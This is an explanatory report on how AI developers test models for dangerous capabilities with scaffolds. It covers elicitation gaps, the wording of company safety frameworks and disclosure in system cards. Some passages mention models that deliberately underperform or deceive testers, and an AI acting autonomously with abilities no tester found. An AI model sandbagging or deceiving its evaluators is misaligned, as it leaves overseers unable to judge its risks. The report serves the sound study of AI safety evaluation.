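# The best-available-scaffold standard in tests for dangerous AI capabilities

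## What a scaffold is, and what it means to test with the best one

A language model on its own turns text into more text. Developers let it open files, run programs or search the web by wrapping it in software that passes its requests to tools and returns the results. This software is called a scaffold, and the model and scaffold together are called an agent.

AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The company first sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its published policy, known as a frontier safety framework, requires stronger safeguards. Testers then give the model tasks that stand in for the danger and compare its score with the score that would indicate it has reached the threshold. A model well below that score can be released with ordinary safeguards. A model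 that reaches it needs more, such as tighter security around its weights (the numbers that training produces) or filters on what it will answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers also acted on unclear results in 2025, adding safeguards to models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people make weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy under which the company runs deeper tests if preliminary ones cannot rule this out.

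All of this depends on a score, which in turn depends on the scaffold. A weak scaffold can make a capable model look harmless. This is the reason for the best-available-scaffold standard, the requirement or claim that a test used the strongest scaffold obtainable at the time. OpenAI put the standard in writing in April 2025, when it promised to test with "the best presently-available scaffolds".

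### The parts of a scaffold

Two studies of source code show what scaffolds contain. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines 13 open-source scaffolds for coding agents, and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines eleven systems, including those of the large AI companies. "Harness" is mostly a synonym for "scaffold", though some writers distinguish the two. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. In the wide sense, "scaffold" covers both. An "evaluation harness" is different. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term for the infrastructure that gives tasks to an agent and grades the outcome.

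The system prompt contains the standing instructions on what role to play, how to format an answer and when to stop. A scaffold may also give the model tools. Rombaut counted between 0 and 37 tools per scaffold, but the long lists mostly split up the same few abilities (reading, searching, editing and executing code), and a command line alone can cover them all.

The control loop sends the conversation to the model, runs any tool call the model returns, appends the result and repeats. Seven of Rombaut's 13 scaffolds rely mainly on this cycle, called ReAct, for "reason and act". Others take the model through fixed stages, or search a tree of possible actions and backtrack from bad branches.

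Long tasks can produce more text than fits in the context window, which is the amount a model can read at once. One minimal scaffold crashes when this happens. SWE-agent, from Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, keeps the first tool result and the most recent ones and drops those in between. Several others have a model summarise the history, which risks losing details that matter later. Google's Gemini CLI runs an extra turn to check for such losses. Some scaffolds also keep a memory between sessions.

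A scaffold also handles failed attempts. Aider, a coding assistant, runs tests on the model's edits and returns any error messages to the model so it can try again. Agentless generates 20 candidate repairs by default and picks one by majority vote. The last part is the budget, a cap on tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), steps, time or money. An agent that reaches the cap one step before solving the task usually gets the same score as one that made no progress.

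### One task, two scaffolds

GAIA, a public set of 466 questions for general AI assistants, shows these parts at work on harmless tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the same models on the same questions with a ReAct loop and with a design made up of a planner, an actor and a rater. In an invented question in GAIA's style, the model gets a spreadsheet of the films a cinema showed in March, with the director and the tickets sold for each. It must work out how many tickets went to films released before 1970 and answer with only a number.

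Under the ReAct loop, the model reads the question and the tool descriptions, then writes a line of reasoning and a Python command to open the spreadsheet. The scaffold runs the command and appends the rows to the conversation. The model then looks up the release year of each title, and the scaffold appends those results too. A 1956 film and its 1998 remake share one of the titles. The top search result is the remake, so the model records 1998, adds up the remaining old films and submits a total that is too low. The loop ends when the model submits, and the scaffold has no later step that checks the answer.

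In the planner-actor-rater design, the same model plays all three roles under different prompts. The planner writes a short list of steps and is told not to call tools or attempt an answer. The actor gets the tools and follows the plan. The rater reviews the answer and returns a verdict, with a reason if more work remains. Suppose the actor submits the same wrong total, and the rater notices that the search result names a different director from the spreadsheet. The planner adds a step to match directors, and the actor's next total is right. The score rises from zero to one with the same model weights and the same question.

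A rater can also make results worse, since rejecting a correct answer can lead the actor to replace it with a wrong one. On GAIA's harder questions, Starace found that the more structured designs recovered from tool errors more often than the plain ReAct loop, and suggested the rater's second look as a possible reason without testing it. The tools differed as well as the designs, because the ReAct loop had a web browser while the other design had a search tool and a text editor, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

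### Scaffolding, fine-tuning and extra computation

Scaffolding is one form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its elicitation techniques include improving prompts, providing tools, choosing among several answers, using agent scaffolds and having copies of a model work together. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such methods improved models about as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training would.

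Fine-tuning continues a model's training and changes its weights, so strictly speaking it produces a different model. Adding test-time computation leaves the weights unchanged and allows longer reasoning or more attempts at each task. Changing the scaffold also leaves the weights unchanged, but alters the prompts, tools and loop around the model.

These distinctions are hard to maintain in practice. Voting among 20 candidate repairs is a design choice, but it also takes twenty times as much sampling. Barbaste and colleagues point to Lingma SWE-GPT, whose developers trained it jointly with the working process it would follow, so its weights contain part of what a scaffold usually supplies. Ten of the 13 scaffolds in Rombaut's study route work to more than one model, often using a cheaper one for routine steps. If the helper is stronger than the model under test, the score measures the two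 models together.

Testers of dangerous capabilities have reason to train a model as well as scaffold it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) notes that prompting may miss the worst a model can do, especially when anyone can download the weights and retrain them. If reinforcement learning (training by reward) also fails to bring out a dangerous capability, the case for safety is stronger, provided the model does not hide its ability during training.

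### The two gaps

Write S(m, s) for the score of model m with scaffold s on a fixed set of tasks, and A(t) for the scaffolds available by date t. The best achievable score at that date is

B(m, t) = max S(m, s), over all s in A(t).

A tester at date t₀ tries only some members of A(t₀) and reports the highest score among them, M. The maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over all of it, and A(t) grows as new scaffolds appear. So for any later date t₁,

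M ≤ B(m, t₀) ≤ B(m, t₁).

Under-elicitation is the difference between M and B(m, t₀), or how much higher the model could have scored with methods that already existed. Later scaffold gain is the difference between B(m, t₀) and B(m, t₁). Suppose the tester measures 34%, the best scaffold available at the time would have given 41%, and a scaffold published a year later gives 52%. Under-elicitation is then 7 percentage points, and later scaffold gain is 11.

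Testers can reduce under-elicitation by doing more work before the test, but this doesn't reduce later scaffold gain unless they develop future scaffolds early. They also can't try every scaffold. Six parts with three options each make 729 scaffolds, and running all of them on 100 tasks, with five attempts per task, would take 364,500 runs.

The gaps are harder to separate in practice than in the algebra. Rombaut found that 11 of the 13 scaffolds combine several standard loop patterns. If a scaffold published in June only recombines parts that were already available in January, its gain counts as progress, even though a more thorough tester might have found the combination in January. Restricting A(t) to finished scaffolds keeps the definition usable, but it excuses some neglect by testers.

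The inequality assumes that the tasks, grading and budget stay fixed and that old scaffolds keep working. If the later run also gets ten times the tokens, part of the rise comes from the extra tokens. Midway through Starace's experiment, Anthropic's interface began to return an error code that the published client software could not read, and the resulting fault affected 314 attempts. When scaffolds break and nobody repairs them, A(t) loses members and B can fall.

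### When the best score is partly luck

The inequality also treats S as a true average, whereas a test gives only an estimate. If five scaffolds would each solve 40% of tasks in the long run, and each is tried on 100 tasks, the standard error of each result is about 4.9 points. If the five errors are independent, the highest of the five results will average about 45.7%, though no scaffold is better than 40%. Running all five on the same tasks tends to make their errors correlated, which reduces the overstatement but doesn't remove it.

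The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate true performance, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this inflation on public leaderboards, where each entry is a model together with any scaffold it uses. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks with 173 entries at the time, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, with an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimate for the top entry ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single model's score is also inflated when developers tune its prompts or programs on the same items used to score it. The paper's remedy is to choose the prompt or program on some items and score it on others.

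An inflated score in a safety test initially errs on the side of caution. But a later re-test that uses that score as its baseline will understate how much newer scaffolds have added.

For repeated attempts at a single task, Anthropic's guide uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent with an independent 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. An attacker who can recognise a success and easily try again really has that 88% chance, but one who gets a single try has only a 10% chance.

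### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

One scaffold is enough to show that a capability exists. If M reaches the threshold score, then B(m, t₀) does too, unless the score was luck, and no scaffold built later can change that. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a success conclusive for the task tested, but warn that test tasks may not represent real ones well. A company that reports its model has crossed a threshold therefore has little need to prove that its scaffold was the best.

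A rule-out claim, that the model lies below the threshold, covers every scaffold the relevant people could use for as long as the model stays in use. A low M is not enough to establish it. The safety margin, the distance between M and the threshold score, has to be larger than under-elicitation and later scaffold gain combined. If the threshold score in the earlier example is 50%, the margin is 16 points, but the two gaps add up to 18. The rule-out was true on the test date, since the best available scaffold would have given 41%. A year later it is false, because better scaffolds have raised the same model's score to 52%.

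Anthropic warns in its guide that, with current models, a score of zero across all attempts at a task is more often a sign of a broken task than of an incapable agent. It recommends keeping a worked solution to prove that the task can be done.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capability, because testers have no principled way to know when elicitation is complete. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) similarly concludes that behavioural tests give only a lower bound unless the model cooperates. A model that deliberately underperforms with every scaffold would leave the inequality intact but make B misleading. Taken strictly, these arguments mean that testers cannot prove a capability is absent. Testers can still make the weaker claim that particular people with particular means are unlikely to elicit it, but a rule-out claim is useful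 only if testers specify who those people are and what means they have.

### Best available to whom, and for what

Which scaffolds are available depends on who is using the model. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart say testers should elicit more capability from the model than attackers can. A company's own testers can have an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose it if the weights leak. Outside testers may be worse off than the developer, whose own scaffold may be private. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company it quotes half marks for elicitation because the company's policy listed methods without tying them to what potential attackers might do. Barnett and Thiergart warn that an AI system acting on its own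 might use abilities that no tester found, so matching human attackers is not enough to test for that risk.

The best scaffold also depends on the model. In Starace's experiment, a design that writes a full plan before acting gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its highest score on the harder GAIA questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 its lowest. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described an earlier scaffold that had to clear the context and start afresh because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon as the context window filled. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the resets became unnecessary and the engineer removed them.

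Which scaffold is best also depends on the task. The engineer's later design added a separate evaluator to check the work, which helped on tasks at the edge of what the model could do alone but was needless overhead on easier ones. A scaffold that performs best on software repair may therefore be a poor choice for a test of laboratory planning, and anyone who claims to have used the best scaffold has to name the tasks on which it was best.

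Money and labour limit which scaffolds a tester can use, so the best scaffold under a cap of a few dollars per task may differ from the best one for a well-funded team with a month to spare, and the two may produce different scores. In one trial, the task was to build a program for making retro video games. The Anthropic engineer's planner-and-evaluator scaffold cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the scaffold produced a playable game. Tuning scaffolds also takes labour. By Starace's account, the evaluation group METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its best-known study and did less tuning for the rest.

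Finally, the claim needs a date because A(t) changes over time. It should use the elicitation date, the date up to which the testers considered scaffolds, which can be well before the test run or publication. Even a few months matter. When Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight scaffolds at two points one quarter apart, they had to substantially revise three of their earlier observations.

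## What frameworks and codes promise about elicitation

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks. Seven of these contained a passage on eliciting a model's full abilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the passages are a paragraph long. They differ on whose scaffolds count, as of what date and with what resources, and on who decides whether the testers did enough.

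### OpenAI: the best scaffold and a lower bound

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's tests as attempts to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. Testers use the most capable system settings, "the best presently-available scaffolds", and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since a refusal could look like inability.

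The sentences around that last phrase narrow its meaning, though on its own it could cover any scaffold in the world. OpenAI explains that these measures approximate the high end of what it expects from people trying to misuse the model, so the best scaffold represents what a strong attacker would use. Testers should also adapt the measures to the access such people will have. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, for example, testers should also fine-tune the model, because attackers could do the same. OpenAI doesn't guarantee this level of effort and says only that its evaluations are "intended to" approximate it.

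OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. "Presently" could refer to when testers chose the scaffold, when they ran the test or when the model came out. "Available" could include OpenAI's private scaffolds or be limited to those outsiders can get. OpenAI also doesn't say which tasks a scaffold must be best at.

Whose scaffolds matter may depend on the threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help to novices, people with only a basic technical background. A novice probably couldn't build a strong scaffold but could download one, so testing with the best scaffold makes sense if good scaffolds spread. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity describes what "a tool-augmented model" can do, so the dangerous capability includes at least part of the scaffold.

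OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and other elicitation techniques keep improving. It says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments, but doesn't say how large an allowance it makes. It also says it monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

OpenAI judges its own test results, and its procedure does not require anyone outside the company to confirm that the scaffold was the best available. The company sets in advance the scores that would indicate a model has reached a threshold. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper work, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) or tests by outside evaluators. It then makes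 recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It keeps the lower-bound sentence almost unchanged. Its chapter on risk assessment mentions "state-of-the-art evaluations" but doesn't repeat the promise about scaffolds. It does say that OpenAI applies "appropriate safety margins" and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI says it will continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework as well, so the new document doesn't withdraw the scaffold promise.

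The division between the two documents could matter in law. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework fulfils this duty. The promise to use the best scaffolds is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as its own approach and which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. A regulator would therefore have a weaker legal basis for enforcing that promise under the California law than a reader of the Preparedness Framework might assume.

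### Anthropic: what a realistic attacker could elicit

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) starts from what an attacker could do. To keep its ordinary safeguards on a model that needed full testing, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Post-training enhancements are improvements made after a model's main training, and they include scaffolds.

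Anthropic had to make the case in four parts. It had to identify the most serious threats, run tests that gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills, show that serious elicitation also failed, and forecast how results might improve before the next full round of testing. For the elicitation part, it had to show that researchers with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers" still could not get sufficiently useful results. Researchers had to assume that attackers could jailbreak the model (trick it out of its refusals) or steal its weights, so they had to test a version without safety training. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The only specific minimum was basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

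A footnote defines "widely accessible" as open to a moderately resourced group, which excludes techniques that need large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic also included headroom for the chance that, in the months after the test, someone would steal the model or modify it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service and push it over a threshold. It conceded that these effects are very difficult to estimate. If Anthropic couldn't make its case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

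"Moderately resourced" still leaves a lot to judgement, because Anthropic gave no budget, team size or amount of time. The definition also suits the policy's threshold on help to state weapons programmes with expert teams less well than some others, because a state could build the custom infrastructure that the footnote excludes. The wider requirement to consider realistic attackers could cover such a state, but the headroom for later enhancements, read literally, does not.

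The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, was more precise, with rules such as using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer before the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with the general duty to match the efforts expected of adversaries. Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluations was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. A fixed share of compute is easy to audit but may bear little relation to what an attacker can do. At the time of the change, Anthropic also acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

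The duty to match attackers did not last either. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and removed the chapter on capability assessment. Version 3.1, from April, has no elicitation clause outside the changelog. Anthropic says there that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its change notes for versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 list no new elicitation rule. The chapters on risk reports and governance in version 3.4, from July 2026, contain none either.

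Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy still describes thresholds by who might use the model, such as people with basic technical training or expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that these people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The realistic attacker remains part of the safety argument, but the policy no longer specifies how testers should imitate one. Anthropic instead promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evidence and reasoning in regular risk reports.

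This gives testers freedom to change their methods quickly. It also makes the policy harder to break, since "significant effort" has no fixed meaning. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem when it says that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Its main remedy is outside review, which it must obtain when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out a lot of important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, can request a review in other cases. Reviewers comment on whether the information is adequate and the reasoning sound, so they could object to a weak scaffold even though the policy has no rule about scaffolds.

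Besides the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the California law. The framework describes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. The clause missing from the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has abandoned every commitment on elicitation.

### Google DeepMind and the other companies

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google DeepMind says it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that it tests the systems people will likely produce with the model, given the specific threats it has identified. Inference compute is another name for test-time computation. Version 2.0 mentioned only "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations". The newer text is better tied to threats, but "appropriate" leaves the company to decide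 how strong the scaffold should be.

Google DeepMind is more explicit about the limits of its own effort. It says its evaluations have to be conservative because other actors may put significantly more work into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect any other group to try much harder than it does to speed up that research with its models. For that capability, it may also use its own progress as evidence. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

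The remaining companies' wording comes from METR's December 2025 comparison. Meta prepares the test version of its model to account for tools and scaffolding "in the current ecosystem" that a particular threat actor might use. It may also consider what an attack would cost and whether the attacker could get computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. This is a realistic-attacker standard, and the word "current" gives it at least a rough date.

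Microsoft requires its testers to get high performance from the model, but within a limit on resources. They may fine-tune the model, have several agents work together, optimise the prompts, or connect the model to whichever tools "will maximize its performance". They should then extrapolate from the resources they used to those available to the actors in each threat model, though Microsoft doesn't say how. This matters because testers may spend a few weeks on a problem that a determined group could work on for a year.

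Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the "outer bounds" of a model's critical capabilities. The passage METR quotes doesn't mention scaffolds, attackers or a date. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promises to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools so that it doesn't underestimate its models.

METR doesn't count xAI, the developer of the Grok models, among the companies with an elicitation clause. xAI relies instead on numerical limits. For example, it will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That measures how often the system refuses, so an outsider can learn little from it about what the model could do once somebody overcame the refusals and gave it a good scaffold.

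### The European Union's Code of Practice

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which METR quotes, commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming. The appendix's examples of techniques include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adapting the scaffold, tools and test-time computation. Signatories must also match their elicitation to the relevant misuse actors and to the model's expected use.

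METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, quotes the Code's definition of "state-of-the-art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A company that uses the same scaffold as its competitors may therefore fall short if researchers have already produced a better one. Because the forefront moves, the standard also depends on the date used, but the elicitation passage gives no rule for choosing that date.

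The Code combines two standards that most companies treat as alternatives. The state of the art is the minimum, and the test also depends on the likely attacker and the expected use. A signatory would have to match criminals whose scaffolds were better than those in published research, and the words "at least" suggest that it should use the published scaffolds even if criminals had worse ones. Expected use also covers accidents and models acting on their own, where there may be no attacker to imitate.

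METR's template shows how a threshold can include elicitation in its definition. One version sets the cyberattack threshold at the point where "an elicited AI model" can succeed half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A new scaffold could move a model past this threshold without any change to its weights. METR says the template doesn't represent its own recommendations, but under this wording the danger clearly comes from the model together with whatever people can build around it.

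The table sets the texts side by side. The entries for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon cover only the passages that METR quotes.

| Text | Whose scaffolds count | As of what date | What resources | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | The best available, as a stand-in for a strong attacker | "Presently", with no date | Highest settings; fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides |
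| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not specified in the risk chapter | No date; later progress counts as uncertainty | Not specified | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Those a realistic attacker could use | Test date, plus headroom for the following months | Enough to extrapolate to attackers; later enhancements open to a moderately resourced group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
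| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 | No rule | No rule | "Significant effort" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with outside review in some cases |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Those in systems people will likely build | No date | "Appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute | The company's internal governance |
| Meta | Those a particular threat actor might use | The "current ecosystem" | May reflect the actor's money, computing power and facilities | Not specified |
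| Microsoft | Setups that maximise performance | No date | Extrapolated to the actors in the threat model | Not specified |
| Amazon | Not specified | No date | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.2 | State of the art, matched to misuse actors and expected use | No date | At least state-of-the-art techniques | The company, which reports to the EU AI Office |

### Best anywhere or realistic attacker

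The two standards can be written in the notation used earlier, where A(t) is the set of scaffolds available by date t and B(m, t) is the best score any of them gives model m. Let Aᵣ(t) be the part of that set that an attacker with resources r could use, and let Bᵣ(m, t) be the best score within that part. Then

Bᵣ(m, t) ≤ B(m, t).

The best-anywhere standard is therefore at least as strict. Suppose a score of 50% would signal that a model has reached a threshold. The model scores 54% with a specialist company's private scaffold, but 43% with the best scaffold a moderately resourced group could assemble. A tester would conclude that the model has reached the threshold if they count every scaffold, but that it is 7 points below if they count only those the group could use.

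If the specialist company publishes its scaffold four months later and others can run it cheaply, the group's score rises to 54%, although nobody has invented anything new. Under the realistic-attacker standard, a result can go out of date because somebody invents a better scaffold or because an existing one spreads. The best-anywhere standard allows for existing scaffolds spreading from the start. Anthropic's headroom was a way to deal with both, but in this example it would have needed to be more than 7 points just to cover the spread of the company's scaffold.

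The inequality depends on A(t) containing every scaffold in the world. In practice, a company can test only the scaffolds it can get. An intelligence agency or criminal group may have a better one that it keeps to itself, so even a company that used the best scaffold available to it would have tested with a weaker scaffold than the attacker's. Google DeepMind's warning that others may put in more effort applies here. A promise to use the best available scaffold is stricter than a realistic-attacker promise only if the company has access to scaffolds at least as good as the attacker's.

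A company that counts every scaffold may also put heavy restrictions on a model that no likely attacker could misuse, which would hinder legitimate users. For this kind of reason, Anthropic argued in version 2.2 of its policy that safeguards should be proportional to risk. Under the realistic-attacker standard, testers can also use a description of the attacker to choose relevant tasks and tools.

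Outsiders would find it hard to verify either claim. They could disprove that a company used the best scaffold by finding one that already existed when the company ran its tests and that gives a higher score on the same tasks and budget. But to do this they need the tasks and a version of the model that rarely refuses, which companies may not share. And even if they try many scaffolds and find none better, they can't prove that the company's was the best.

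A claim about realistic attackers is harder to disprove. If an outsider gets a higher score, the company can answer that a realistic attacker wouldn't have had the skill or money, and "moderately resourced" is too vague to settle the dispute. A claim about a team of five experienced programmers with $50,000 and three months would be much easier to check, though someone would still have to justify the choice of team.

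In some cases the two standards nearly coincide. Explaining a change to its security rules in May 2025, Anthropic said its main scenario for novices making weapons involved large numbers of people with access to unguarded models. With thousands of people trying, the relevant scaffold is closer to the best one any of them finds than to the average, especially if they share it. For automated AI research, the developer is probably the strongest user, so its best scaffold is also the realistic one. The standards differ most for threats from small groups with limited means, and for abilities that only an expensive private scaffold brings out.

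A sensible rule would base the resources for a test on the attacker's and require the best scaffold obtainable with them. Microsoft's clause and the EU Code come closest to this. Under such a rule, a company would still have to state the resources it assumed and allow for scaffolds becoming cheaper, and neither text specifies how much to allow.

### Promising the best and calling it a lower bound

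OpenAI's promise to use the best scaffolds is consistent with its statement that the result is only a lower bound. The promise is about how hard OpenAI tries before a release, and the lower bound is about what may happen afterwards. This reading fits the reason OpenAI gives, which is continuous progress in scaffolding. OpenAI doesn't mention under-elicitation, the other reason a score can be too low.

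The more serious tension is that test scores give only a lower bound on a model's capability, but under OpenAI's framework the Safety Advisory Group may conclude from scores below the preset levels that a model lacks a "High" capability, and recommend no further action. A lower bound alone can't support the claim in the framework's introduction that OpenAI's evaluations "have so far shown" that its most advanced models cannot yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards.

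A rule-out claim also needs a large enough safety margin. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, but it does not publish a margin size or a method for choosing one. For a model that deliberately underperforms, OpenAI's framework suggests using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored had it tried. It proposes no similar bound for scaffolds, although a rule-out claim requires one.

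The newer OpenAI document partly closes this gap. It treats a model as dangerous when testers can't rule the danger out, which is consistent with calling the score a lower bound. It also requires safety margins but doesn't state their size, so an outsider can't tell whether a margin would cover a typical improvement in scaffolds or only a very small one.

Amazon's phrase "outer bounds" is a reasonable description of what its testers aim for, but it is wrong about what a test can establish because, as OpenAI points out, a better scaffold may appear the next month. OpenAI's wording is more candid about this limit, which helps decision-makers avoid treating a low score as final.

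Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the most coherent approach on paper. It combined headroom, forecasts and a duty to assume the worst if the case failed. But the forecasts were informal, and the current policy no longer includes the clause. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, set to give warning that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. It may lower or raise them, or test more often, if progress shows that its buffer is no longer adequate. This works only if the company knows how many points a new scaffold is likely to add before the next test.

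## What system cards and risk reports disclose

Outsiders checking whether a company kept such promises have to start with what it publishes. Most test results appear in a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Some developers also write longer reports on risk. Anthropic published two in 2026, in February and August, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation.

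To judge a claim that a test used the best available scaffold, a reader needs to know which scaffold and version the testers used, which tools the model had, how many tokens and attempts it got, and when the testers chose the scaffold. The reader also needs to know whether the testers tried any other scaffolds, because without a comparison the claim is only the company's opinion.

### Eight developers in November 2025

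In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared eight developers' publications, for one model each, against the EU Code's clause on state-of-the-art elicitation. It listed the techniques that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported, and entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute gave no scores in this comparison and didn't explain how it searched, so the result is only a rough count of the developers that had published anything on the subject.

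For GPT-5, OpenAI reported applying scaffolding, prompting and custom training where relevant, but according to the institute it didn't specify which tests used which technique. A reader who sees a low score therefore can't tell whether the model had a scaffold suited to that test. Anthropic was more specific about Claude Sonnet 4.5, reporting that the scaffold it used in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, reset the context and summarised the history automatically.

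Google DeepMind reported that its machine-learning research tests gave Gemini 2.5 Pro either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way. Many short runs give an agent more chances to get lucky, while a few long ones let it finish work that takes more than 45 minutes.

The table sorts the institute's descriptions by detail. "Not listed" means that the institute's entry doesn't contain the detail, though the developer may still have published it.

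| Detail | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Partly stated: resets and automatic summaries in CyberGym | Partly stated: used "where relevant" | Partly stated: agent harness, with reflection loops |
| Scaffold version | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tools | Stated: code editor and terminal in cyber tests | Partly stated: tool use in cyber tests | Partly stated: tool use in cyber tests |
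| Token or time budget | Partly stated: flexible token limits in cyber tests | Not listed | Stated: length and number of runs in AI-research tests |
| Attempts | Stated: five in a virology test | Stated: 12 in cyber tests | Stated: 10 to 50 in cyber tests |
| Elicitation date | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Comparison with another scaffold | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The number of attempts is the easiest of these details to find. None of the three entries includes the scaffold's version, its date or a comparison with other scaffolds, the three details that would help most in checking whether it was the best of its time.

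"Not Mentioned" in the elicitation table doesn't prove that a developer published nothing about its scaffold, because a developer can describe its scaffold without calling it elicitation. A companion table, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), records how developers described the set-up of their tests more generally. One entry lists an agent harness and Inspect, AISI's testing software.

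The omissions are also a year old. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, and xAI says the card describes its evaluation method for each. Grok 4.20 has two modes, one of which uses a single agent, so a reader would also need to know which mode xAI tested.

### Budgets, comparisons and the system under test

Some 2026 documents give more detail about budgets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports curves instead of single scores, showing how performance changes with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does on a problem. If a model solves 20%, 30% and 40% of tasks at three rising levels of effort, its performance is still climbing at the highest level, so an attacker with a bigger budget would probably get better results. If the scores were 20%, 39% and 40%, extra thinking would seem to add little, at least with that scaffold.

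An error in a stated budget can change what a score means. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28 and corrected it six days later, replacing "a 1M token limit" in one section with "an unlimited token budget". A failure is stronger evidence about the model and its scaffold when there is no limit, because under a limit the agent might only have run out of tokens.

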